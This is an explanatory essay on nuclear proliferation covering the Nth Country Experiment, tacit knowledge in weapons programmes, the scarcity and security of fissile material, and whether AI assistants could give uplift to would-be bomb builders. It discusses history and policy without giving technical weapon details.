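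The organisers did not claim that just anyone could have done it. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested that they would not. He said Livermore selected its physicists strictly, and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly still, looking for people who had shown they could do independent research. Although the three were new to weapons, he put them in the top quarter of American physicists with PhDs.

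### The case for doubt

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argues that people should not cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design, because the public evidence does not show that the experiment's design would have worked. He relies on the few unredacted sentences of the review by Eby and Germain, which the Department of Energy partly declassified in 1995 along with the rest of the project's summary report.

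In one of them, the reviewers say that two of the physicists' numbers disagreed with Livermore's detailed calculations, which used programs the physicists did not have. Elsewhere they call confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted" and say that another consideration required a more conservative prediction. The text around these remarks is missing, as are the report's main conclusions, including those on whether the design was practical.

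Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a bomb since 1945 has been gaining confidence that it will work as intended. American and Soviet designers could correct their equations and judgement using test explosions, but the Livermore physicists had none. Wellerstein's hunch is that their weapon would have yielded a few kilotons at most. He thinks three physicists with more experience and some knowledge of engineering and chemistry might have done better.

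When Wellerstein wrote this, he could find no sign that anyone except the physicists had expected the design to work as planned. The laboratory's account of the briefings, which the National Security Archive published in January 2025, provides some of the missing evidence. It includes Frank's statement, written down within a few years of the work, that the experiment succeeded. It also describes how the laboratory isolated the physicists and records Frank's doubt that any three physicists could have done it.

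The released report does not include the evidence that would settle the argument. It lists close to a hundred questions from the briefings, but the Department of Energy removed most of the answers. The missing answers include whether any document had been particularly misleading, what the physicists would now tell their spies to steal, and what Livermore would have done if the experiment had failed. The release also omits the results of the hypothetical test. The National Security Archive has appealed against the deletions, partly because it suspects that officials withheld material they had already declassified elsewhere.

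The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Eby and Germain questioned the predicted yield, but in their surviving remarks they never say that the weapon would have failed to explode. "Same order of magnitude" is also a loose phrase, which a physicist might use for anything within a factor of ten of the Hiroshima bomb's yield of about 15 kilotons. A design that fell well short of the prediction could still have satisfied Frank. Most likely, Dobson and Selden designed something that would have produced a nuclear explosion but predicted its size badly. Nobody can confirm that without access to the missing pages.

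A disappointing yield would matter more to some users than to others. A government that wants to deter its neighbours has to persuade them, and its own commanders, that its weapons work. Wellerstein says a terrorist group might be satisfied with a much smaller explosion, but he doubts that one would choose a design this complicated, so he thinks little can be learned about terrorism from the experiment. Selden thought a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources, but the experiment did not test that.

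### The student designs

John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate who designed a weapon on paper in 1976, had much less support than the Livermore team. He wrote his paper for an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson, who gave him an A. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, published in Princeton's alumni magazine, Phillips found most of what he needed in public sources and filled at least one gap with a guess.

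Phillips and Dyson then took the story to the press because they wanted to publicize their point that no real nuclear secrets remained. The coverage made Phillips famous as the "A-Bomb Kid", and people at Princeton argued for months about whether his design would work. The story also grew more dramatic as others told it. In Lange's version, the French and the Pakistanis asked for a copy and Phillips politely refused. Time later reported that Pakistani agents had tried to kidnap him.

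Dyson was a distinguished physicist, but he was grading a seminar paper and did not have to show that the bomb would explode. As far as the public record shows, Phillips, unlike the Livermore team, had no weapons laboratory to check his numbers against its own calculations.

Dimitri Rotow, another amateur, also produced bomb designs in the 1970s. According to Wellerstein, critics said that neither man had a good way to know whether his designs would behave as he expected. Wellerstein says the same of the Livermore design. The criticism applies more strongly to the students, because experts at least examined the Livermore design in detail. It shows only that the designs were unproven, and some may have been sound.

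The three cases show that several people without weapons experience could get as far as a detailed design on paper. They don't show how many others tried and failed, because those attempts would not have been in the newspapers.

### The experiment as an early uplift study

The Nth Country Experiment resembles modern studies of marginal uplift in some ways, and parts of it were very careful. The organisers chose participants with no secret knowledge of weapons, restricted their sources, and kept a written record of their questions and the help they received. Weapon designers then assessed the result, whereas modern testers often have to rely on judges who know much less about the subject.

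Even so, the isolation may not have been perfect. The project's summary report had a section on "possible security leaks" that the physicists had noticed in the open literature and at the laboratory. Officials have removed the details, so readers can't tell whether the leaks were trivial or gave the physicists an important hint.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment had no comparison team. It tested what capable people could do with public literature and the laboratory's support, but not how much more they could do with extra help. To measure the value of secret documents, Livermore would have needed a second team with access to some of them. Researchers measuring the value of an AI assistant today would likewise need teams with and without one.

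They would also need more than one team of each kind. If one team with an assistant finished in two years and one without took three, the assistant might have saved a year, or the faster team might have had better physicists. Livermore had a single team whose membership changed along the way, so its result cannot show how much of the success came from the sources and how much from the people.

Judging by the records now public, the organisers also had no agreed measure of success. They never told the physicists what yield would count as militarily significant. If the committee had set a figure in advance and the government had later released the result, the argument between Frank's supporters and doubters would have been much shorter. Researchers running a modern trial would normally decide beforehand what counted as finishing the task.

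Livermore's support staff answered only the questions put to them, so Dobson and Selden sometimes had to find out for themselves that they had asked for the wrong calculations. The two physicists found that framing the right questions was much of the work. A chatbot might have saved them time, because it often volunteers background, corrects the question and suggests what to ask next. But a chatbot also makes mistakes, whereas the staff were reliable and had some of the best computers of the period, so the physicists could trust the calculations they received.

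An assistant's effect also depends on who uses it. If the Livermore design was sound, people like Dobson and Selden could already produce one without AI, so an assistant could shorten their work but not give them a new ability. Such people could probably do even more without AI today, because more literature is public and an ordinary laptop is far more powerful than the machines Livermore used in 1964.

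The experiment offers very little guidance about less able people, because nobody with only an ordinary science degree, or no science degree, took part. An assistant might help such people reach the level of Livermore's recruits, or it might only help them write something that looked like a weapon design. Such a document could easily fool both the users and a careless examiner.

If Wellerstein is right that the design was weak, that doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for worrying about AI. The physicists' lack of a sound basis for trusting their yield estimate would have been a bigger problem than any lack of general knowledge. A chatbot can give a confident estimate, but no one should trust it without checking it against evidence from real weapons, most of which is secret.

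The experiment also provides no evidence about building a weapon. According to the National Security Archive, the physicists apparently specified their design in enough detail for a machine shop to make the device, but the organisers had excluded manufacture from the start, and no shop tried. Frank was sceptical about how much written information could achieve. He told his audiences that many people after the war had believed in a secret of the bomb that would fit on a few sheets of paper, but that most technical people thought passing on knowledge and understanding was much harder.

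Repeating the experiment with AI would be possible in principle but hard to do openly. Several teams would have to try to design nuclear weapons, and anything they produced that went beyond declassified information might be Restricted Data. The reviewers would need clearances, and the public might again learn only whether the work had succeeded. Researchers outside government therefore have to study safer tasks and judge how far the results apply to weapons.

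## Why is building a weapon harder than knowing how it works?

Livermore's physicists stopped at a design on paper, and James Frank doubted how much written information could achieve. MacKenzie and Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh who study how technical knowledge spreads, made a full argument for a similar view in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

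They distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and send it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but hardly any could explain. Children learn it by trying and falling off.

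The argument is that designing and making nuclear weapons takes physics and also tacit knowledge, some of which people can learn only through practice or from someone who already has it. If so, a government without experienced people can't simply copy an existing weapon, even from very good documents, and has to reinvent part of it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi were mainly interested in disarmament. They thought that if the world stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the last skilled people would die without successors and the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". Ritchie (2023) builds on this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex. The same premises also apply to newcomers, who never had the skills.

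### What Los Alamos underestimated

The belief that the physics is most of the job is older than the bomb. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Wigner thought the only difficulty was producing the fissile material, and that putting a bomb together afterwards would be easy and obvious. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, guessed that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems.

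The first staffing plan for Los Alamos, from the autumn of 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Many of them worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had expected to be simple or had assumed the armed forces could handle.

That growth is good evidence that clever people can badly misjudge the practical work, but weaker evidence about tacit knowledge. Part of the growth came from a decision to do some materials work at Los Alamos instead of at the production sites. The staff were also doing everything for the first time, and much of what they learned was ordinary research that they could write down for others. To show that documents were not enough, MacKenzie and Spinardi needed cases of people who had the documents and still struggled.

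Mackenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. By then the laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines, which contained a great deal of explicit knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, they write that the designers were emphatic that the programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

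In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in 2013 in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis reports that the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapon designer. He draws partly on MacKenzie and Spinardi's work, so his article does not independently confirm theirs. The designers also had some incentive to call their judgement irreplaceable, since their budgets depended on it. They worked on advanced weapons, which probably demand more judgement than the first-generation fission weapons a newcomer would attempt.

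### Programmes that had the documents

The Soviet bomb project is the closest thing to a test of how much documents can help a country build a weapon. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for Moscow, handed over a sketch and a detailed description of the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet government had many other documents as well. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, mentions about 3,000 pages of new intelligence. A physicist who joined the intelligence service after the war found some 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American.

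Soviet designers, who were among Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full backing, needed four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that reports from spies did not solve all the problems, and that Soviet engineers had to redevelop many of the skills themselves.

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain had experienced people as well as documents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off British access to American work. Britain also began by copying the Nagasaki bomb, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project had and ended up with a noticeably different weapon.

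Neither the Soviet nor the British case fully supports the argument. The Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war and had to create a whole nuclear industry, so its engineers could have understood every page and still waited years for plutonium. Total time is therefore a poor measure of how much the missing skills mattered. If experienced people were the main thing a newcomer lacked, Britain should have been much quicker than the Soviet Union, but it was slower. Perhaps too few of the British veterans had worked on manufacture, or Britain spent less. The comparison at least shows that a few experienced people cannot replace an industry.

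Dennis gives a cleaner example from the United States. When the government founded its second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in 1952, the new designers had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge and had plenty of money and fissile material. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device was still standing. But the Livermore group had deliberately tried something new, so novelty may explain the failures just as well as inexperience does.

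Pakistan may be the most telling case. According to press reports, China gave it a weapon design in 1982 and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a weapon. If the reports are right, a lack of documents or fissile material can't explain the delay, as it might in other cases, though Pakistan may have had political reasons to go slowly.

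### Delay or prevention?

The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built the bomb, so they acquired whatever skills they lacked at the start. Dennis accepts this and calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, spend more on trial and error and take longer. The delay is still valuable to an intelligence agency because every extra year gives other governments time to notice the programme and respond.

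MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that some things make building a bomb easier. Later programmes know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to make, which the Manhattan Project did not. Engineers can pick up relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly, and they thought South Africa had done so to some extent.

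Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, but the people who teach it need not be weapon builders. Carrigan (2007) found in *Learning to build the bomb* that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own scientists and very rarely hired foreigners for important work. These states often sent their first generation of scientists abroad to train in civilian laboratories, then brought them home. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, mostly in peaceful technology.

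Foreign training does not always help the government that pays for it. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, sent many young scientists to Western laboratories starting in the 1950s and later ordered work on a bomb. But thousands of technical professionals, including several he had been counting on, left for better careers in the West, and some of those who stayed worked against the weapons programme.

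After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unemployed weapon scientists would sell their experience to other states. Carrigan reports that the feared exodus never happened and that most who emigrated went to the West. Six years later, Dennis mentioned an apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran.

A government that does want to buy expertise may also struggle to recognise it. After the Second World War, Argentina recruited at least 184 scientists and engineers from Germany. President Juan Perón put one of them, an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter, in charge of a secret project to produce controlled fusion. In 1951 Perón wrongly announced that Richter had succeeded. Richter had never published a peer-reviewed paper, and the head of Argentina's physics association was scathing about him.

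Tacit knowledge can also become explicit or be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but today laboratories buy a machine. Some of the skills that earlier weapons programmes struggled to acquire have presumably been replaced in the same way, but Iraq and Libya both found that purchased equipment still needs competent people to run it. Whether an AI assistant could replace more of these skills is a separate question.

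### Later programmes took longer

Weapons programmes have become slower even as more of the relevant knowledge has become public, which suggests that knowledge is not the main obstacle. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted 17 states that had launched a dedicated effort to get the bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started in or after 1970, only three had succeeded, taking about 17 years. Six had given up, and Iran's outcome was uncertain.

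His chart shows when each programme started and how many years passed before it succeeded or was abandoned. The table combines these dates and durations with information from the historical accounts about people and organisation.

| Programme | Start | Outcome in Hymans's chart | People and outside help | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Success after 4 years | Leading physicists with extensive intelligence on the American bomb | Police supervision, but scientists kept much of their autonomy |
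| Britain | 1946 | Success after 6 years | Veterans of Los Alamos | Professional, with scientists largely in control of their work |
| Libya | 1970 | Gave up after 33 years | Few people able to use the equipment it bought | Dependent on foreign suppliers |
| North Korea | 1980 | Success after 29 years | Some purchases from abroad | Authoritarian, though outsiders know little about it |
| Iraq | 1982 | Ended after 9 years | Capable scientists, later exhausted and divided | Bullying, impossible deadlines and changes of plan |

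The seven early bars average 7.6 years and the three later ones average 17.3. The later bars are South Africa at 5 years, Pakistan at 18 and North Korea at 29, so their average depends heavily on North Korea. Without it, the average falls to 11.5 years.

North Korea's dates are also debatable. Hymans starts its programme in 1980 and counts 2009 as its first minimally successful test, because he considers the 2006 attempt a failure. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), however, he said that North Korea had been trying for at least 30 years and probably more like 50. A start around 1960 would put it in the early group. That group's average would rise to nearly 13 years, slightly above the average for Pakistan and South Africa, and the slowdown among successful programmes would disappear.

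The early dates are uncertain too. The Soviet program is counted from 1945, although Kurchatov was already reading thousands of pages of intelligence the year before. The British program is counted from 1946, which leaves out Britain's wartime work.

Hymans's other finding, the fall in the success rate, is more robust, but it depends on which programmes count. He leaves out states that he thinks only explored the idea, such as Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. If Germany's wartime work counted as a serious attempt, it would no longer be true that every determined early programme succeeded. Hymans acknowledges that all such lists are unreliable, but says that he mostly kept another team's classifications so that nobody could accuse him of manipulating the data, and that other lists show the same trends.

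Even with these doubts, many confident forecasts have been wrong. In 1976 the strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that within ten or fifteen years building bombs would not be difficult, even for comparatively non-industrial countries with government support. Two former American weapons officials, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised and determined society could build a bomb in less than three years. In the 1990s, most official American and Israeli estimates put an Iranian bomb no later than 2000. Officials then moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. Iran's delay was partly political, but forecasters who looked mainly at technology kept expecting weapons too soon.

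### Management as an explanation

Hymans blames management for most of the slowdown. A weapons programme needs large numbers of scientists, engineers and technicians to work carefully for years, share results and admit mistakes. He argues they do this best when political leaders let them run their own work. Most early programmes were in states with professional bureaucracies that gave experts some protection. Many later ones were under rulers who could dismiss or jail scientists at will, and who interfered more the more they wanted the bomb.

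Much of Hymans's evidence comes from Iraq. According to *Botching the Bomb* (2012), an article he adapted from the book, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the programme and set groups of scientists against each other, made them repeat work that others had finished, and demanded changes that made earlier work almost useless. In 1987 he asked the head of one team how long it would take to get a first enrichment machine running. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rushed machine broke on its first test run.

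According to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013), Kamel relied on black-market suppliers to make up lost time, which exposed Iraq's programme to foreign scrutiny. After ten years and about $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium of its own.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found large, well-equipped secret plants in Iraq, and many outsiders wrongly concluded that Saddam had been within months of a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated in a 1997 report that Iraq might have made one from its own material by 1994 at the earliest if nobody had interrupted it. Hymans thinks even that date was too early.

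Libya bought enrichment equipment and weapon plans from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. When IAEA inspectors arrived after Libya gave up its programme in 2003, they found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Dennis questions how Libya could have acquired the skill to use it unless Khan had set up a branch of the Pakistani weapons complex there.

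China is the most interesting success, because it was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao Zedong, yet tested a bomb nine years after starting. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts. "As a manager, I am a servant," Nie liked to say. The bomb was ready in 1964, three years ahead of schedule and two years before Mao's Cultural Revolution sent many of the scientists to work on farms. Hymans argues that a merely competent manager would not have finished in time.

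This explanation fits well with MacKenzie and Spinardi's. People acquire tacit knowledge by working at a problem for a long time, noticing failures and teaching each other. A manager who demands results in 45 days and punishes bad news prevents this, even when the staff have good written sources.

But Hymans admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure. Historians can also easily find bad management in a programme they know failed, and one who knew only that China had succeeded would have good reason to look for a good general. The Soviet Union fits the theory only if its physicists kept their autonomy inside a police state. They may well have, but then a country's type of government is not enough to predict how its weapons programme will go.

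### Sanctions, sabotage and political will

The main rival explanation is that other governments made the work harder. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, obliges most countries to accept inspections, and exporters restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Hymans replies that these measures were weak until the early 1990s, about 20 years after the slowdown began. Inspectors and Western intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's programme until the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. His point about timing is good, but it doesn't address diplomatic pressure, which could work without inspectors. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, its main ally, so we can learn little about engineering or management from its failure.

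A shortage of money explains less of the difficulty than one might expect. Hymans calculates that the states that succeeded were poorer on average when they started than the states that failed, with incomes of about $3,800 per person compared with $5,500, at 1990 prices.

Military attacks and sabotage have had mixed effects. An Israeli air strike in 2007 apparently set back or ended Syria's effort. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor seems to have had the opposite effect, angering Iraq's scientists and pushing Saddam into a dedicated weapons project. American bombs mostly missed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, but the country's defeat and the inspections that followed ended the programme. War therefore cut the programme short after nine years, and nobody knows how many more it would have needed. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iranian equipment in 2010, but Iran's programme was already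 25 years old, so the worm cannot explain its earlier delays.

Some governments may have wanted the bomb less than others. Hymans tried to rule this out by counting only states whose leaders had decided to build one, and he argues that leaders often lose interest because a programme is going badly. He also points to France, where several prime ministers tried to ignore the decision of 1954 and the scientists still tested a bomb just over five years later. But a lack of interest could also make a programme go badly. Leaders' interest, management, diplomacy and technical difficulty probably all contributed, and 17 cases are too few to separate their effects.

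None of these explanations makes a shortage of published physics the main problem. Far more was public in 1990 than in 1950, and the extra information did not visibly speed up the programmes that could use it, though some might have been even slower without it. A programme that started slowly could still succeed. In 2012 Hymans described North Korea as having shown only a bare minimum of explosive capacity, but it now has dozens of warheads.

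Hymans thinks that if so many governments struggled, people should be very sceptical that a terrorist group could build a weapon. That seems right for a group that wanted to do everything a state does, including producing its own fissile material. It is less certain for a group that had obtained the material and wanted a single crude device. Such a group would not need a reliable arsenal or a large bureaucracy, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's concession about short cuts would apply to it. But it would still have to find people with the right practical skills, keep them together in secret and give them time to make mistakes.

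## How much does the shortage of fissile material settle?

Every type of nuclear explosive needs fissile material, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues. Many people who doubt that a chatbot could matter base their argument on this, since a chatbot can't supply plutonium. A group that somehow obtained fissile material would skip the part of the work that has taken most governments the most time and money.

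### Why the material is hard to make

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that weapons need. Separating it out is expensive, and so is making plutonium. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on fissile material and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed and built. Livermore's cost estimates for a small country in the 1960s showed a similar imbalance.

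The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, considers it "virtually impossible" for a terrorist group to make its own fissile material. Terrorists would probably have to get it from a state, which the center calls very difficult but not impossible.

Governments can build the plants but have trouble hiding them. An enrichment programme needs unusual equipment, often from abroad, and hundreds of trained people, any of whom might talk. Iraq's purchases drew foreign attention, though outsiders still missed most of its programme.

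Enrichment plants may also have become easier to hide. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report based on interviews with 32 experts, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain that modern enrichment costs less, uses less energy and gives fewer outward signs than older methods. One interviewee stressed that a weapons programme needs far less enrichment than a civilian power programme, so its plant can be much smaller. Material production is still the most visible part of a weapons effort, but other governments can't count on detecting it in time, even with AI's help.

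### How much already exists

Anyone who can get existing fissile material doesn't need to make more. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), put the world's stock at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025. The IPFM is a group of independent experts who estimate what each government holds, since several governments publish little or nothing.

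| Tonnes, start of 2025 | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 1,240 | 570 |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Under international safeguards or monitoring | about 8 | about 165 |

The common claim that the world's fissile material is guarded and accounted for depends largely on what its owners report. The last row shows that international inspectors check less than a tenth of the total and less than 1 per cent of the highly enriched uranium. The plutonium figure even includes about 15 tonnes in Russia that the United States may monitor under a 1997 agreement, though IPFM thinks American inspections there are unlikely at present. Nearly all the rest is guarded by the nuclear-armed governments that own it. They have strong reasons to protect it, but outsiders can't verify how well they do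 so or whether their records are right.

Weapons-usable material can now be stolen from fewer countries. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Security*, 20 states have at least a kilogram of it, down from 40 in 2005. Efforts to dispose of the large stocks have gone less well. The United States ended a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the plutonium to industry instead. In October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement under which both countries were to dispose of some of their plutonium. India and Pakistan are still producing material for weapons, and outside experts believe Israel is too.

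The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material sets the level of protection by category. The strictest rules apply to Category I, which begins at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. These legal thresholds determine when a government must apply the strictest protection, and are not estimates of how much material a weapon needs. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, describe the usual protection as armed guards, fortified barriers and, more recently, computer security.

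### Thefts and smuggling

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, reported by 145 participating states. Very few of them have anything to do with weapons. Only 14 per cent involved nuclear material of any kind, a category that includes ordinary uranium. About 8 per cent, or 359 incidents, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and some of those were frauds in which the seller had no radioactive material.

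Much of the rest is lost industrial equipment and contaminated scrap metal. The IAEA (2025) judged that three of the 147 incidents states reported in 2024 were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. The total rose to 236 in 2025, but the agency attributes the increase to states reporting older incidents late (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). The database also contains 730 thefts or attempted thefts, more than half of them during transport. Most of the material that states report stolen or missing consists of radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which thieves may take for resale or scrap value.

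Weapons-usable material turns up rarely and in small amounts. The IAEA (2019) counted 12 trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2018. Most seizures were of a few grams, and the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2016), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, found that no reported seizure had involved enough for a nuclear explosion, though an attempted theft from a Russian facility in 1998 may have come close.

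This record has an obvious weakness, because it consists mainly of failed attempts. A smuggler who succeeded would not be in the database, and the IAEA says it doesn't know how many sales have succeeded. States report voluntarily, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out that only governments and certain international organisations can see the full entries.

Some of the seized material may also have been a sample from a larger stock. In Moldova in 2011, police caught smugglers selling highly enriched uranium. The smugglers claimed to have much more, and they had found a real buyer, from Sudan. The uranium closely resembled material seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and in Paris in 2001. The Belfer Center took this resemblance as a sign that smugglers had held a stolen stock of unknown size since the 1990s.

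So the figures are fairly good evidence against a thriving market. Thirty years of busy trade would presumably have led to more than a handful of mostly tiny seizures. The figures are much weaker evidence that no group could ever get enough material, because getting enough would take only one theft that nobody reported or noticed.

### Could a group with the material make a crude device?

Experts have argued since the 1970s about whether a terrorist group with enough fissile material could make a crude device, much bulkier and less reliable than a state's weapon.

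The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded in 1977 that a small and capable group might manage it. Its chapter on *The Non-State Adversary* also listed people who might steal nuclear material to sell or to hold for ransom, so a theft would not necessarily mean that someone was building a bomb.

Wier and Bunn came to a similar view in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006). They wrote that a nuclear attack might be among the hardest things a terrorist group could attempt, and that people should not exaggerate the danger. But they thought a well-organised and sophisticated group might be able to carry one out. If a highly capable group had enough material, they saw "few grounds for confidence" that it would fail. According to the Belfer Center, where Bunn works, classified government studies in the United States, Russia, Britain and Australia have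 also found it plausible that a sophisticated group with the material could make a crude bomb.

The political scientist John Mueller is the best-known sceptic. He argues that a group would have to complete a long series of steps, from finding a corrupt insider to moving a finished device to its target, and that a failure or an informer at any step would end the plot. He has tried to estimate the odds of success, and thinks it so unlikely that governments should worry about it much less than they do. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay on two books that warn of the danger, also calls the threat of a home-made device "greatly exaggerated", though its author insists that nobody should dismiss it.

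The two sides are partly answering different questions. Wier and Bunn ask what a highly capable group could do once it had the material, while Mueller asks how likely any group is to complete every step. A person could consistently believe that a group with the material would have a fair chance of success and that hardly any group will ever get it.

There is also a real disagreement about how much skill a crude device takes and how easily a small group could assemble one in secret. The evidence on tacit knowledge supports those who think it would be hard, but it comes from states that wanted reliable weapons, and a group content with one crude device might get by with short cuts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists’ Nuclear Capabilities* reports that experts think a crude weapon would be far easier to build than the compact, reliable ones in American arsenals, but predicts that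 nearly all terrorists would find conventional weapons more practical.

Neither side has much public evidence. "Few grounds for confidence" expresses a lack of reassurance, and Wier and Bunn could not point to a group that had built a nuclear device. The government studies are secret, so outsiders know their conclusions but not the reasoning behind them, as with the Livermore design. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear device, as sceptics can point out, but no terrorist group is publicly known to have had enough material to try. That record is therefore evidence of how hard it is to get the material, and almost no evidence of what would happen once a group had it.

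### Aum Shinrikyo

Very few terrorist groups have seriously tried to get nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, written by American and Russian experts in 2011, names al-Qaeda and groups from the North Caucasus. It identifies only one other terrorist group known to have systematically sought nuclear weapons, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo.

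Aum is best known for releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, which killed 13 people and injured thousands. It was unusually well equipped for a terrorist group. Estimates of its wealth run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion, and it had recruited science graduates from good Japanese universities. It also had thousands of followers in Russia in the early 1990s, when security at Russian nuclear sites was at its worst.

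The cult's leaders inquired in Russia about buying a nuclear warhead, and they bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia where members looked for uranium. Both efforts failed. The search for uranium suggests that they had not thought the problem through, because mined uranium is useless for a weapon without an enrichment industry. Aum then concentrated on chemical and biological weapons.

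Aum had money, scientists and Russian contacts but never obtained fissile material, which is good evidence that the material is the bottleneck. Its failure can't settle the argument between Wier and Bunn and their critics, because Aum never reached the stage they disagree about. There are hints that it would have struggled there too. The cult tried several times to attack people with biological agents, whose raw materials are much easier to get than plutonium, and as far as anyone knows it killed nobody that way. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, demanded quick results from frightened subordinates, much as Hussein Kamel did in Iraq. But the cult did make sarin, so its scientists had some ability.

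Islamic State, which had territory and far more money than most terrorist groups, apparently got even less far. In 2016, the Belfer Center found no public evidence of a focused nuclear effort, but it cited a New York Times report that the group had spent more than a year trying to buy "red mercury", a mythical substance that swindlers sell as an ingredient for nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center thought this might show both an interest in nuclear weapons and a lack of real expertise.

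### The Vienna workshops

In 2025 two organisations brought AI developers and nuclear security experts together to discuss what AI might change: the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training institute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the largest AI companies set up to work on safety. Lackner and Kara, who wrote the Vienna Center's report, describe two virtual meetings, in July and October, and several separate consultations.

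The organisers considered people who misuse general-purpose AI models to do serious harm, and concentrated on the theft of Category I material and sabotage that releases dangerous radiation beyond a facility's boundary. They left out the risks of using AI inside nuclear facilities. They also left out weapon design, because outsiders can make little progress on it without classified information.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) calls getting suitable material the "principal bottleneck" and treats a lack of dangerous knowledge as a smaller obstacle. The Forum therefore suggests that strengthening security at nuclear facilities may make more sense than focusing on the capabilities of AI models. Lackner and Kara agree that most of the responsibility will fall on the nuclear security community, partly because developers can't control what people do with open-weight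 models. They still want developers to build safeguards into their models, and they recommend regular informal meetings where developers and the nuclear security community can share what they know.

The participants' main worry was that AI could help people piece together and exploit public information about nuclear sites. Some questioned how much of this was new, since older software can also sift large amounts of data.

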